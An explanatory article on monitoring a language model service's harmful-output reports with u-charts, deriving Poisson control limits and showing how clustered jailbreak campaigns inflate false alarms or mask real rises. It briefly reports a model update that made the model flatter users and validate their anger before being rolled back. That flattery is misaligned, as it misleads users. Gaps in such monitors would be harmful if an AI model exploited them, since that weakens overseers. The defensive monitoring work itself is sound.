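# Monitoring harmful outputs per million queries with u-charts, and how clustered jailbreak campaigns break the Poisson limits

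## Harmful-output reports, query volume and control charts

A company that offers the public a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, forbids some outputs, for instance working malicious code or help with planning an attack. Safety training and filters stop most of these, but some get through, and with enough traffic even a very rare failure happens every day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That model produces one harmful output a day on average, and people send language models billions of queries a day. A company therefore has to work out which days are worse than usual, rather than treat each harmful output as a sign that something has broken.

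Factories and hospitals have long used control charts for this kind of problem. One type, the u-chart, suits counts of events when the amount of activity changes from day to day. A u-chart of harmful outputs would plot the number of reports per million queries and raise an alarm when that rate differs from its average by more than chance would explain. The alarm limits are based on the assumption that reports arrive independently, but people who attack AI models often do so in bursts.

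### How a report comes about

A harmful-output report is one logged case of a deployed model producing something its rules forbid. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, these cases usually come from user complaints and from automated systems, including classifiers, which are programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. Human reviewers then examine some of the cases. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its own model, Claude, with special prompts or extra training. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several can run at once during a conversation, each to detect a different kind of harm.

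Detection also happens at different speeds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast filters that screen text as the model produces it, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs. A report may therefore enter the log within seconds of the output or much later. A daily chart should date each report by when the output was produced, and its counts for the most recent days will be slightly too low until the slower checks are finished.

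Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Production incidents differ from harmful outputs, so the figure is only weak evidence here, but it is a reason to keep user complaints in the count.

A flagged conversation may turn out not to be a violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff review a flagged conversation in context and may dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* also mentions user complaints that the company closed because it found no violation. A company could chart raw flags, which arrive quickly but include many mistakes, or confirmed cases, which are more accurate but depend on how many reviewers are working that week. Either works if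 the company sticks with its choice. The chart should exclude refused requests either way, since they produced no harmful output.

### Outputs, reports, users and incidents

Suppose 50 people copy the same prompt from a forum and each gets three harmful outputs from a model, for a total of 150. Classifiers catch 100 of them, and people who saw the outputs also complain about five of those, so the log contains 105 reports unless someone merges the duplicates. The number of incidents could be 1, 50 or 150, depending on whether an incident is defined as the shared prompt, a user or an output.

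Real figures have the same ambiguity. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI sent 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child-abuse material. The two totals are so close that one might take them for the same thing counted twice. OpenAI explains that they aren't: several reports can concern one user or one image, and a single report can contain many images. (These figures also cover material that users upload, so they are not a count of model outputs.)

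"Incident" is the most loosely defined of the four terms. The definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires that harm has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near misses. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. The report is the practical unit for a control chart because it is what the log contains. However, counting reports misses outputs that nobody noticed, and a better classifier will raise the count even if the model hasn't changed.

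### Why the count needs a denominator

Suppose a service logs 320 harmful-output reports from 80 million queries on one day, and 420 from 120 million queries on another day some months later. Reports per million queries fell from 4.0 to 3.5, but the number of reports rose by 31%, so a manager who looks only at the counts may well start asking what went wrong with the model.

Exposure is the amount of use that could have produced a report, measured here in millions of queries. Quality engineers call it the area of opportunity; *Attribute Charts*, a textbook chapter on control charts for counts, gives square metres of painted surface and eight-hour shifts as examples. The rate, labelled *u* on control charts, is the number of reports divided by the exposure. One could also divide by users or conversations, and people disagree about which denominator is right.

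Companies often publish counts without a denominator. The August 2025 version of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gave 690,000 banned accounts for January to June of that year. For the same months of 2026, Anthropic gives 11.4 million, more than sixteen times as many. Growth in use presumably explains some of the increase, and better detection may explain more. The description of the count has also changed, from violations of the Usage Policy alone to violations of that policy, the consumer and commercial terms, or the rules on supported countries. OpenAI's child-safety reports rose by 69% over the same interval, to 126,597 in the first half of 2026 according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which also gives no measure of use alongside the count.

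Dividing by the number of queries corrects only for growth in use. If a company installs a more sensitive classifier in March, its reported rate goes up that month even if the model produces harmful outputs at the same rate as before. OpenAI warns in its cover letter that changes to products, policies or measurement methods can move its numbers from one period to the next. A company charting its own rate would need to mark the dates of such changes on the chart.

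### What a control chart does

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s for manufacturing. It is based on a distinction between two kinds of variation. Even when the process is stable, the number of harmful-output reports varies from day to day, because millions of people ask different things and the model's answers are partly random. One day might bring 309 reports and the next 331, and nobody could find a reason for the difference. Statisticians call this routine variation, or common-cause variation. Other changes have an assignable cause, which an investigator could find and perhaps remove. For example, a new version of the model might refuse less often, or an engineer might have switched off a filter by accident.

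To build the chart, an analyst computes the average over a stretch of past data (the baseline period) and draws control limits above and below it, usually at three standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between a plotted value and the true average when only chance causes the difference. The analyst then plots new points as they come in and treats any point outside the limits as an alarm.

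*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) puts the chance of a false alarm at about 0.003 per point when the process is healthy and the plotted values are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). On a daily chart, that is roughly one false alarm a year. If the values aren't normally distributed, the strongest guarantee is that no more than about 11% of points will fall outside the limits, which could mean 40 false alarms a year. Even that guarantee requires the analyst to calculate the standard error correctly, and bursts of reports distort that calculation.

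An alarm is a reason to investigate. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe it as an indication of a potential change, after which the people in charge may act or carry on as before. At an AI company, mundane explanations are worth checking first, such as a classifier update, duplicate logging or an error in the query count. The same applies to points below the lower limit, which could mean either that the model is safer or that a detector has stopped working.

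If the reports are genuine, the remedy depends on where they come from. Reports that begin with a new release and come from all sorts of users suggest a problem with the model, and the company can restore the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on Sycophancy* describes one such rollback. An update on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. If the reports come from a handful of accounts, the company can act against those accounts. OpenAI may disable an account, ban others belonging to the same user and try to stop that user from opening more. Anthropic can also add instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation to steer its answer, which is quicker than a rollback and less drastic than a ban. The chart alone can't justify any of these steps, because a daily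 total doesn't show who sent what.

No one appears to have published a u-chart of harmful-output reports from a deployed language model, though companies may keep such charts internally. Some published work is related. *Continuous Production Eval* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends control charts for quality metrics in live traffic, including the X-bar chart, which tracks averages of measurements rather than counts of events. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting when a stream of data departs from its baseline. It also mentions work on control charts for systems of several AI agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents change. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) works at the scale of a single answer, with alarms raised while the model is still producing it. The u-chart is therefore a proposal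 for this use, and any illustration of it must rely on invented numbers.

### The Poisson distribution and its conditions

To set limits, the analyst has to know how much a stable rate varies by chance. For counts of rare events the standard answer is the Poisson distribution. If the average count per day is $\lambda$, the probability of seeing exactly $k$ events on a given day is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

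where $e$ is about 2.718 and $k!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$. Take the model that Angell and colleagues imagine, with its million queries a day and one harmful output a day on average.

| Harmful outputs in a day | Probability | Days per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 134 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 134 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 67 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 22 |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 7 |

About a week's worth of days each year have four or more harmful outputs, at least four times the average, with no change in the model or in its users. (Angell and colleagues' footnote treats the chance of at least one harmful output in a day as roughly 1. The average is 1; the chance is 63%.)

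The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. If a service averages 320 reports a day, the daily count should typically deviate from that average by about 18. The u-chart uses this property, so the analyst needs only the average and the exposure to draw the limits.

SPC for Excel's *Small Sample Case for c and u Control Charts* (2008) requires that events be distinct, independent and rare, and that their number be proportional to the area of opportunity. *Attribute Charts* adds that the average rate must be stable. This means each query should have the same small chance of producing a report, and one report should not make another more likely.

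A few reports per million queries is rare enough for the Poisson model. But queries clearly don't all have the same chance of producing harm, since a request for a soup recipe carries less risk than a question about explosives. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave each a single answer, always choosing the most likely next word. Over 10,000 randomly varied answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Even an innocent rewording could change the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude.

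Even if some queries are more likely than others to produce a harmful output, the daily total still follows the Poisson distribution closely, as long as each chance is small and the queries don't affect one another. The mean is the sum of the individual chances. A change in the mix of queries does cause problems, such as when a news story prompts far more people than usual to ask about explosives for a week.

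Deliberate misuse breaks the condition that one report should not make another more likely. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce output that its safety training or filters should prevent. A campaign is a set of attempts with a common cause, which may be one operator behind many accounts, one user trying repeatedly in a single session, or one prompt that strangers copy from each other. A jailbreak that has worked once will often work again, because the next person sends much the same words to the same model. The first report therefore makes further reports more likely until the company blocks the jailbreak or users lose interest.

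Companies already look for such groupings. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find misuse that shows up only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. It also compares spikes in an account's activity with typical use. Statisticians have met a similar difficulty in charts of social media activity. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention that the analyst has to separate human posts from bot posts before such a chart can describe people's activity.

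## How a u-chart sets limits from query volume

A hypothetical service averages 4 harmful-output reports per million queries and usually handles 80 million queries a day, so the expected count on a normal day is 320 reports. Traffic falls to 50 million queries on some days and reaches 120 million on others. For now, this example assumes that reports arrive independently, as the Poisson distribution requires.

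### Deriving the limits

Let $n$ be the day's exposure in millions of queries, $u$ the true rate per million and $c$ the number of reports. If $c$ follows a Poisson distribution, its mean is $nu$ and its variance is also $nu$. The chart plots the rate $c/n$, and dividing a random quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{c}{n}\right) = \frac{nu}{n^2} = \frac{u}{n}$$

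The standard error of the daily rate is the square root of this, $\sqrt{u/n}$. Iowa State University's *Control Charts for Counts (Attributes Data) Part 2*, a set of lecture slides, follows the same steps and puts the limits three standard errors either side of the true rate. In practice nobody knows the true rate, so the analyst substitutes an estimate from past data, written $\bar{u}$:

$$\bar{u} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{u}}{n}}$$

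The centre line stays flat at $\bar{u}$, but the limits move closer to it on busy days, because more queries give a more precise estimate of the rate. The width of the limits depends on the square root of the number of queries, so halving the distance between them takes four times the traffic.

The estimate $\bar{u}$ is the total number of reports divided by the total exposure, which usually differs from the average of the daily rates. Suppose the past data are one day with 60 reports from 10 million queries (a rate of 6.0) and another with 480 reports from 120 million (a rate of 4.0). The average of the two rates is 5.0. Pooling gives 540 reports from 130 million queries, or 4.15, which is much closer to the rate most users experienced. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (Menssen, Dammann and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula with a plain average of rates, while Iowa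 State University and SAS's *Constructing Charts for Nonconformities per Unit (u Charts)* weight by exposure. If the counts are Poisson with a single underlying rate, pooling is better because it has a smaller sampling error.

The exposure has to be in the same units as the rate. With $\bar{u} = 4$ per million and $n = 80$, the limits are 4 ± 0.67. Entering $n$ as 80,000,000 by mistake gives limits of 4 ± 0.0007, and nearly every day falls outside them. As long as the units match, reporting the rate per thousand or per billion queries doesn't change which days fall outside the limits.

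### The limits on quiet and busy days

| Queries that day | Expected reports | Standard error (per million) | Limits (per million) | Limits as report counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 200 | 0.28 | 3.15 to 4.85 | 158 to 242 |
| 80 million | 320 | 0.22 | 3.33 to 4.67 | 266 to 374 |
| 120 million | 480 | 0.18 | 3.45 to 4.55 | 414 to 546 |

A rate of 4.6 per million is therefore unremarkable on a normal day but raises an alarm on a day of 120 million queries.

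On a normal day, the example service's limits are 17% either side of the average. This is narrow by the standards of health care, where most u-charts are based on far fewer events. ELFT's *U Chart Formula* (2025), from a National Health Service trust in London, uses an example with 256 incidents, at an average of 10.9 per thousand occupied bed days. For a month with 1,033 bed days, its limits are 1.2 and 20.6, or about 89% either side of the average.

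A simpler chart, the c-chart, plots raw counts between fixed limits. One set up for 80 million queries would have limits of about 266 and 374 reports. On the 120-million-query day, the usual rate would produce about 480 reports, and the c-chart would raise an alarm even though the rate had not changed. Missing a real increase is more worrying. If 300 reports came from 50 million queries, the rate would be 6.0 per million, far above the u-chart's upper limit of 4.85 for that day, but the c-chart would raise no alarm because 300 is within its limits.

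This mistake is easy to make without noticing. In the charting software that SigmaZone's *u Chart How-To* describes, the setting for the amount inspected defaults to "Constant", and a user who leaves it there gets a chart of raw counts with no error message. But charting counts loses little if exposure barely changes. *Calculating Control Limits*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares the two charts on monthly hospital infections, where the number of patient-days was fairly steady. It concludes that the u-chart adds little there, and that people find 23 infections a month easier to grasp than 7.5 per 10,000 patient-days.

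### The baseline period and later monitoring

Statisticians call the baseline period Phase I and the later monitoring Phase II. In Phase I, the analyst computes provisional limits and looks for past points outside them. NIST's handbook *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* explains that the analyst investigates those points, may discard some, and then recomputes the limits. The limits then stay fixed in Phase II.

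If a logging fault produced 700 reports on one day of Phase I at the example service, the analyst should drop that day from the baseline. The decision is harder when a high day has no known cause, because dropping every such day would make the limits too narrow and cause false alarms throughout Phase II.

SPC for Excel's *u Control Charts* (2007) recommends at least 25 periods of data before computing limits. In *Plotting basic control charts*, Mohammed, Worthington and Woodall (2008) consider the advice to use 20 to 25 points reasonable for a related chart, but they would still use a shorter series with provisional limits and update them as data come in. They also warn that samples must be fairly large for a chart to perform as theory predicts.

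Twenty-five normal days would give the example service 2 billion queries and about 8,000 reports, so the standard error of $\bar{u}$ would be $\sqrt{4/2000}$, or 0.045 per million. Even a small error in the baseline shifts the limits on every later day. If $\bar{u}$ came out two standard errors too low, at 3.91, the upper limit on a normal day would be 4.57 instead of 4.67. About 0.6% of days with no change in the underlying rate would then exceed the limit, roughly four times the usual share.

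Menssen and colleagues object that the usual formula ignores this uncertainty altogether. The basic form of their alternative, a prediction interval, adds the variance of the baseline estimate to the variance of the new count. In terms of rates, with $N$ for the total exposure in the baseline, the limits become

$$\bar{u} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{u}}{n} + \frac{\bar{u}}{N}}$$

This correction widens the limits by only 2% with 25 baseline days of equal traffic, and by about 10% with five. A company with months of logs can probably ignore it, but one that has just released a model and wants limits within the week should apply it.

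A baseline also goes out of date. Mohammed and colleagues would recompute the limits when the definition of the data is revised or the process changes materially. A new model or a more sensitive classifier would count as such a change, so a company that updates its model every few weeks may use provisional limits much of the time.

Even a good baseline shows only what is usual. NIST notes that a process can be "in control", meaning statistically predictable, and still have an unacceptable average. The example service produces about 320 reported harmful outputs on an ordinary day, and a chart with no alarms does not show that this number is acceptably low.

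### False alarms and missed rises

If the plotted values follow a normal distribution, a daily chart gives a false alarm on 0.27% of days, or one day in 370, which is roughly once a year. For Poisson counts at 80 million queries a day and a steady rate of 4 harmful outputs per million, the exact figure is 0.28%. False alarms are slightly more common above the upper limit (0.17%) than below the lower one (0.11%) because the Poisson distribution has a slightly longer right tail.

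Statisticians call the average number of points before the first alarm the average run length. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (Weiß, 2023) describes 370 as the common textbook choice for a healthy process. For a chart updated daily, that means about one false alarm a year. But a company would probably keep separate charts for different kinds of harm, and with 20 independent charts it should expect a false alarm about every 19 days.

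How quickly the chart detects a real rise depends on the size of the rise and the traffic. If the rate rises by 20%, to 4.8 per million, the expected count from 80 million queries is 384 reports, with a standard deviation of about 20. The chart signals an alarm at 374 or more reports, so the probability of an alarm is about 70%. The next table gives the chance of an alarm above the upper limit on any one day after the rate has risen.

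| Rise in the rate | 50 million queries | 80 million queries | 120 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 7% | 13% | 22% |
| 20% | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| 30% | 86% | 98% | over 99% |

At 80 million queries a day, the chart would detect a 20% rise in the rate of harmful-output reports within two days more than 90% of the time. A 5% rise would take about a month and a half to detect on average, and by then it would have added over 700 reports.

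One way to catch small rises sooner is to use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up each day's deviation from the average, minus a small allowance, so that a persistent excess builds up until it crosses a limit. According to NIST, an ordinary control chart takes an average of 44 points to detect a shift of one standard error, which is a rise of about 5.6% at the example service, while a CUSUM chart with a similar rate of false alarms takes about eight. For shifts of three standard errors or more, the ordinary chart does about as well or slightly better. Mohammed and colleagues report a general view that a combination of charts works best in Phase II.

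Another option is to pool several days into one point. Wheeler, Davis and Brilli (2018), in *The Aggregate Point Rule for Identifying Shifts*, add up the events and the exposure for a run of suspicious periods and plot the result as a single test point, with limits based on the combined exposure. Suppose the example service has five normal-traffic days in a row at about 4.4 per million, each inside its daily upper limit of 4.67. Together they cover 400 million queries, for which the upper limit is 4.3, so the pooled point raises an alarm. Wheeler, Davis and Brilli, who work at a children's hospital in Ohio, have used the rule for over ten years and find that it detects shifts earlier than waiting for eight consecutive points on one side of the centre line. They say the subjective part of the method is deciding whether a change has lasted. But the analyst also chooses which days to pool after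 looking at the chart, which must push the false-alarm rate above 0.27%, by an amount that depends on how often the analyst looks for days to pool.

A daily chart can also miss short failures. If a filter fails for two hours and the rate doubles, there will be about 27 extra reports. The day's total would be around 347, well within the limits. If traffic were even through the day, the hourly average would be about 13 reports, and an hourly chart would raise an alarm at 25 or more. It would have about a two in three chance of detecting the doubled rate in each of the bad hours, but would also raise a false alarm about every two weeks. Whether the hourly chart is worth using depends on how quickly staff can look into an alarm and whether reports arrive within the hour.

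### Rare and severe categories

A chart of all reports can conceal changes in the most severe harms. Suppose 0.05 reports per million queries concern the most severe category, such as usable instructions for a weapon, so the service expects four of these on a normal day. If the number doubled to eight, the total would rise only from 320 to 324, which nobody would notice. SPC for Excel advises against mixing types of defect on one u-chart because their probabilities differ. But the total is still Poisson when the probabilities differ, so the better reason for a separate chart is that common, minor cases hide changes in the rare, severe ones.

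However, the formula works badly when the expected count is four. It gives limits of 4 ± 6 reports, or −2 to 10. Counts can't be negative, so the chart has no lower limit, and even a day without any severe reports can't trigger an alarm. This is appropriate, because such days would occur by chance about once in every 55. Iowa State University recommends stating that the chart has no lower limit rather than drawing one at zero, as some software does. The lower limit is above zero only when the expected count exceeds nine, which for this category would take more than 180 million queries.

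When the expected count is small, reports also exceed the upper limit more often than the formula implies. The formula assumes a symmetrical normal curve, which gives a 0.135% chance of going more than three standard errors above the mean, but a Poisson distribution with a small mean has a longer tail on the right. For an expected count of four, the upper limit is 10 reports, and the exact chance of exceeding it is 0.28%, about twice the assumed rate.

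The remedy is to calculate the limit from the Poisson distribution itself. The analyst looks for the smallest count $k$ for which the probability of $k$ or more reports, given the expected number $n\bar{u}$, is no greater than the chosen false-alarm rate:

$$P(c \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{\infty} \frac{(n\bar{u})^j e^{-n\bar{u}}}{j!} \le 0.00135$$

SAS's software offers limits of this kind, called probability limits. Like the ordinary limits, they vary with exposure, but they are not symmetrical about the centre line. The probability limits for the severe category are as follows.

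| Queries that day | Expected severe reports | Alarm under the formula | Chance of a false alarm | Exact alarm level | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.5 | 8 or more | 0.42% | 9 or more | 0.11% |
| 80 million | 4 | 11 or more | 0.28% | 12 or more | 0.09% |
| 120 million | 6 | 14 or more | 0.36% | 16 or more | 0.05% |

The chances in the last column are below 0.135% because counts are whole numbers. On the 120-million day, for example, an alarm at 15 would have a false-alarm rate of 0.14%, which is slightly too high. One could also argue for allowing a higher false-alarm rate. SPC for Excel allows a total of 0.3% for both limits, and when there is no lower limit, the upper limit can use all of it. The alarm on a normal day would then come at 11 severe reports, the same as under the formula. For a category this serious, the extra false alarms may well be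 worth accepting.

Sources differ on how large the expected count must be for the formula to work. SPC for Excel puts the threshold at two, NIST calls the approximation adequate from five, and Levinson (2012), in *Are Your Attribute Control Charts Obsolete?*, finds that it works best from about four to six upwards. Five seems too low for a chart meant to catch rises, because at that expected count the exact chance of exceeding the formula's upper limit is 0.55%, four times the intended rate. A computer can find the exact limits instantly, so there is little reason to use the approximation for small counts.

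Exact limits prevent excess false alarms but can't make up for a lack of data. If the severe rate doubled, a day with normal query volume would have only an 11% chance of reaching the 12 reports needed for an alarm. Even a tripled rate would raise an alarm on only about half of days. A weekly chart would expect 28 severe reports and would catch a doubling more than 90% of the time, but not until the end of the week. In the meantime, someone should read every severe report individually, whatever the chart shows.

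### Compared with a fixed threshold or a trend line

Many dashboards alert at a fixed threshold, such as 4.7 per million. On normal days at the example service, this would behave almost exactly like the upper control limit. But if an outage cut traffic to 20 million queries, the rate would exceed 4.7 by chance about one day in 18. On the 120-million-query day, a rate of 4.6 would not trigger an alert, even though it is above the upper control limit.

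Hospital data suggest that the choice between control limits and fixed targets affects many decisions. *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004* compared control limits with a performance table based on fixed targets for heart-attack care, and up to a third of the results changed category. This was partly because small hospitals can miss a target by chance alone, and partly because the control limits were centred on average performance rather than on the target. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, quotes an interviewee who complained that ordinary variation sent a red flag to senior staff and the board when there were few resources to respond.

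Unlike control limits, a threshold can mark the highest rate that a company or regulator considers acceptable. A company could draw both on the same chart. If the rate is stable but above the threshold, the company needs a better model or better filters, and investigating yesterday's reports is unlikely to help.

A plain trend line has no control limits, so viewers must judge for themselves whether the latest jump is meaningful. According to *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, people tend to fix on the most recent and most extreme points, even when these are within normal variation, and control limits can reduce that tendency. At the example service, successive daily rates of 3.8, 4.1 and 4.4 are all within two standard errors of the average, even though they look like a worrying climb.

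### What the limits assume

All the figures above depend on the counts being Poisson with one steady rate. Donald Wheeler, in *What About Charts for Count Data?*, points out that limits calculated from a theory, rather than from the observed variation, settle quickly with little data but are wrong if the theory is wrong. In practice that means the following assumptions:

- The query count is accurate. If a logging fault lost a fifth of the queries on a normal day, 320 reports would appear to come from 64 million queries, and the apparent rate of 5.0 would raise a false alarm.
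- What counts as a report, and how likely the company is to detect one, stays the same from the baseline period onwards.
- The underlying rate is the same every day. Suppose weekend users push the rate to 4.4 while weekdays run at 3.84. The overall average is still 4.0 if traffic is even, but weekends alone would produce about 13 alarms a year. Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends would solve this.
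- The expected count is large enough for the normal approximation, unless the analyst uses exact limits.
- Reports arrive independently. When many people copy a jailbreak, they don't, and the false-alarm rate can be far higher than 0.27%.

No real process meets these conditions perfectly. Mohammed and colleagues say this of health care when discussing the p-chart, a similar chart for proportions, and add that experience has shown the chart to be useful even when the data depart grossly from the ideal. But *The I′-chart* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind the choice of chart may be difficult or impossible to verify in practice. A company with millions of logged queries can partly check them using its daily counts. If far more than one healthy day in 370 falls outside the limits, at least one of the assumptions is false.

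## Why clustered reports break the Poisson limits

When a prompt circulates on a forum and produces 105 reports, those reports share a cause. A service with many such clusters has daily totals that vary more than Poisson counts would, which statisticians call overdispersion. They measure it with the dispersion index, D, the variance of the daily counts divided by their mean. Poisson counts have a D of 1. If D is 4, the standard deviation of the counts is twice what the u-chart's formula assumes, so the control limits are half as wide as they need to be.

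### The variance of clustered counts

Suppose that campaigns arrive independently, at an average of $\nu$ a day, and that each produces $X$ reports, where $X$ varies from campaign to campaign. A lone user who gets one harmful output counts as a campaign with $X = 1$. The daily number of campaigns then follows a Poisson distribution, but the daily number of reports doesn't.

To find the variance, sort the campaigns by size. If a share $p_x$ of them produce exactly $x$ reports, the number of campaigns of that size on a given day is Poisson, with a mean and variance of $\nu p_x$. Each one brings $x$ reports, which multiplies the mean by $x$ and the variance by $x^2$. Adding up all the sizes gives

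$$\text{mean} = \nu E[X], \qquad \text{variance} = \nu E[X^2], \qquad D = \frac{E[X^2]}{E[X]}$$

where $E[X]$ is the average size and $E[X^2]$ is the average of the squared sizes. The arrival rate $\nu$ cancels, so D depends only on how large the campaigns are. Bohm and Zech (2013), in *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, derive the same ratio for particle physics, where some detected events count for more than others. The name for a total of this kind is a compound Poisson count.

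D is also the average size of the campaign that a randomly chosen report belongs to. It is larger than the average campaign size because big campaigns supply more of the reports. If nine campaigns produce one report each and another produces 11, the average size is 2 but D is 6.5. A company's limits can therefore be badly wrong even when nearly all its campaigns produce a single report.

If every campaign has the same size $m$, then D equals $m$. A more realistic case is a user who tries again after each success with a fixed probability, say 80%, and otherwise stops. Cluster sizes then follow a geometric distribution, here with a mean of 5. *The properties of the geometric-Poisson exponentially weighted moving control chart*, a study of charts for manufacturing defects, gives the mean and variance of such counts, and their ratio works out as

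$$D = 2m - 1$$

A mean cluster size of 5 thus gives a D of 9. Bohm and Zech's method also divides a clustered count by D to get the equivalent number of independent events. The example service's 320 reports a day would then count as about 36 independent ones.

D also depends on whether the classifier detects outputs independently. Suppose a campaign produces 100 harmful outputs and the company detects half of all outputs on average. If the classifier detects each output independently, the campaign yields about 50 reports and would on its own give a D of about 50. But the outputs of a copied jailbreak look alike, so a classifier that detects one may detect them all. If it is equally likely to detect all 100 or none, the average is still 50 reports per campaign, but D is 100.

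### Frequent small clusters

When each day's total comes from many small campaigns, it still roughly follows a bell curve, only a wider one. The true standard deviation is $\sqrt{D}$ times the Poisson value, so the control limits are only $3/\sqrt{D}$ true standard deviations from the average. The chance of a false alarm on any one day becomes

$$2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\right)$$

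where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| D | Mean cluster size, if geometric | Days with a false alarm | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.4% | 12 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 13% | 49 |
| 9 | 5 | 32% | 116 |

In the last row, the example service would have 64 campaigns a day averaging five reports each. The chart's limits would still be 266 and 374 reports, but the daily count would have a standard deviation of 54 instead of 18. Staff would investigate an alarm about every three days and find only a few more clusters than usual, or slightly larger ones.

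Simulations give similar results. Menssen and colleagues generated overdispersed counts and checked how often a new value fell inside limits meant to contain 95% of values. For c-charts and u-charts, as few as 58% did. For limits of that width, the normal-curve formula gives 62% when D is 5, the highest value they simulated in that test. The gap probably comes from estimating the average from very little past data, in some cases only five groups.

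The same paper reports D for real data. In 49 sets of results from the Ames test, which counts mutated bacteria to check whether a chemical damages DNA, most values were above 1 and the highest was about 8.7. D was less extreme for relapses among multiple sclerosis patients, falling between 1.08 and 2.41 at 31 of 36 treatment centres. We can't infer D for harmful-output reports from these figures, but they suggest that even counts from carefully standardised laboratory work can be far from Poisson.

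Exact Poisson limits also give too many false alarms when reports cluster. For the severe category, with four reports expected a day, the exact limit puts the alarm at 12 reports, which independent reports would reach about once in three years. If severe reports instead come in geometric clusters averaging two, D is only 3, yet the chance of 12 or more is 3.7%, or about once every 27 days, which is 40 times the intended rate. Clustering causes most of its false alarms at the upper limit because overdispersed counts with a low mean are strongly skewed to the right. Menssen and colleagues found that such counts hardly ever crossed a symmetrical lower limit, so nearly all the errors were at the upper one.

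Weiß gives an industrial example with counts of particles, assumed to average 1.48 per sample. A chart that raised an alarm at six or more should have given a false alarm about once in 239 samples. The first alarm came at the 13th, and Weiß concluded that the Poisson model was unsuitable for the data. A company whose new chart raises alarms every week would also have to decide whether the process has changed or the model behind the limits was wrong from the start.

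### One large campaign every few weeks

D alone doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. Suppose the example service has its usual 320 independent reports a day and, once every 20 days on average, a campaign that produces 400 reports in one day. The campaigns raise the mean by 20 reports a day, to 340, and the variance by $400^2/20 = 8{,}000$, to 8,320. D is therefore about 24, and the formula for small clusters predicts an alarm on 54% of days.

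The true alarm rate is about 7% of days. With a baseline average of 340 reports, the limits are about 285 and 395. A day with a campaign has about 720 reports and will almost certainly raise an alarm, but only 4.9% of days have a campaign. Of the other days, about one in 50,000 has a count above the upper limit.

The rest of the 7% are false alarms at the lower limit. The campaigns raise the average from 320 to 340, so a typical quiet day is 20 reports below the centre line. About 2.2% of quiet days fall below the lower limit of 285, compared with 0.11% if the limit had been set from a baseline without campaigns. Over a year, the service would have about 18 alarms on campaign days and eight false signs of improvement.

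The higher average also makes real problems harder to detect. If a new version of the model raised the background rate by 20%, to 384 reports a day, the daily count would exceed the original upper limit on 70% of days. With the limit at 395, it would do so on only 28% of days without a campaign.

Another service could have the same mean and the same D but about 27 small campaigns a day, averaging 12.7 reports each, and no large ones. Its chart would raise an alarm on about 54% of days. The two services' counts differ in skewness. Bohm and Zech show that a total is more skewed than its D implies when many small contributions mix with a few large ones. By their formula, the counts at the service with 400-report campaigns are nearly 16 times as skewed as a simple scaled Poisson distribution with the same mean and variance. At that service, a few extreme days account for most of the variance,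 and counts on the other days hardly vary more than Poisson counts.

Combining days removes this protection. On a weekly chart of the same service, the average is 2,380 reports and the limits are about 2,234 and 2,526. Weeks without a campaign average 2,240 reports, barely above the lower limit, so nearly half of them raise a false alarm. Most weeks with a campaign exceed the upper limit. Overall, about 61% of weeks would produce an alarm, even though the daily chart uses the same data. Pooling days helps detect small changes in independent counts, but here most alarms occur because the average fits neither kind of week.

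This assumes that the baseline contains the usual share of campaigns, but a 25-day baseline has a 29% chance of containing none. The estimated D would then be close to 1, and the analyst would have no reason to doubt the Poisson limits. The baseline also has a 13% chance of containing three or more campaigns. With exactly three, the average would be 368, and about 30% of later quiet days would fall below the lower limit.

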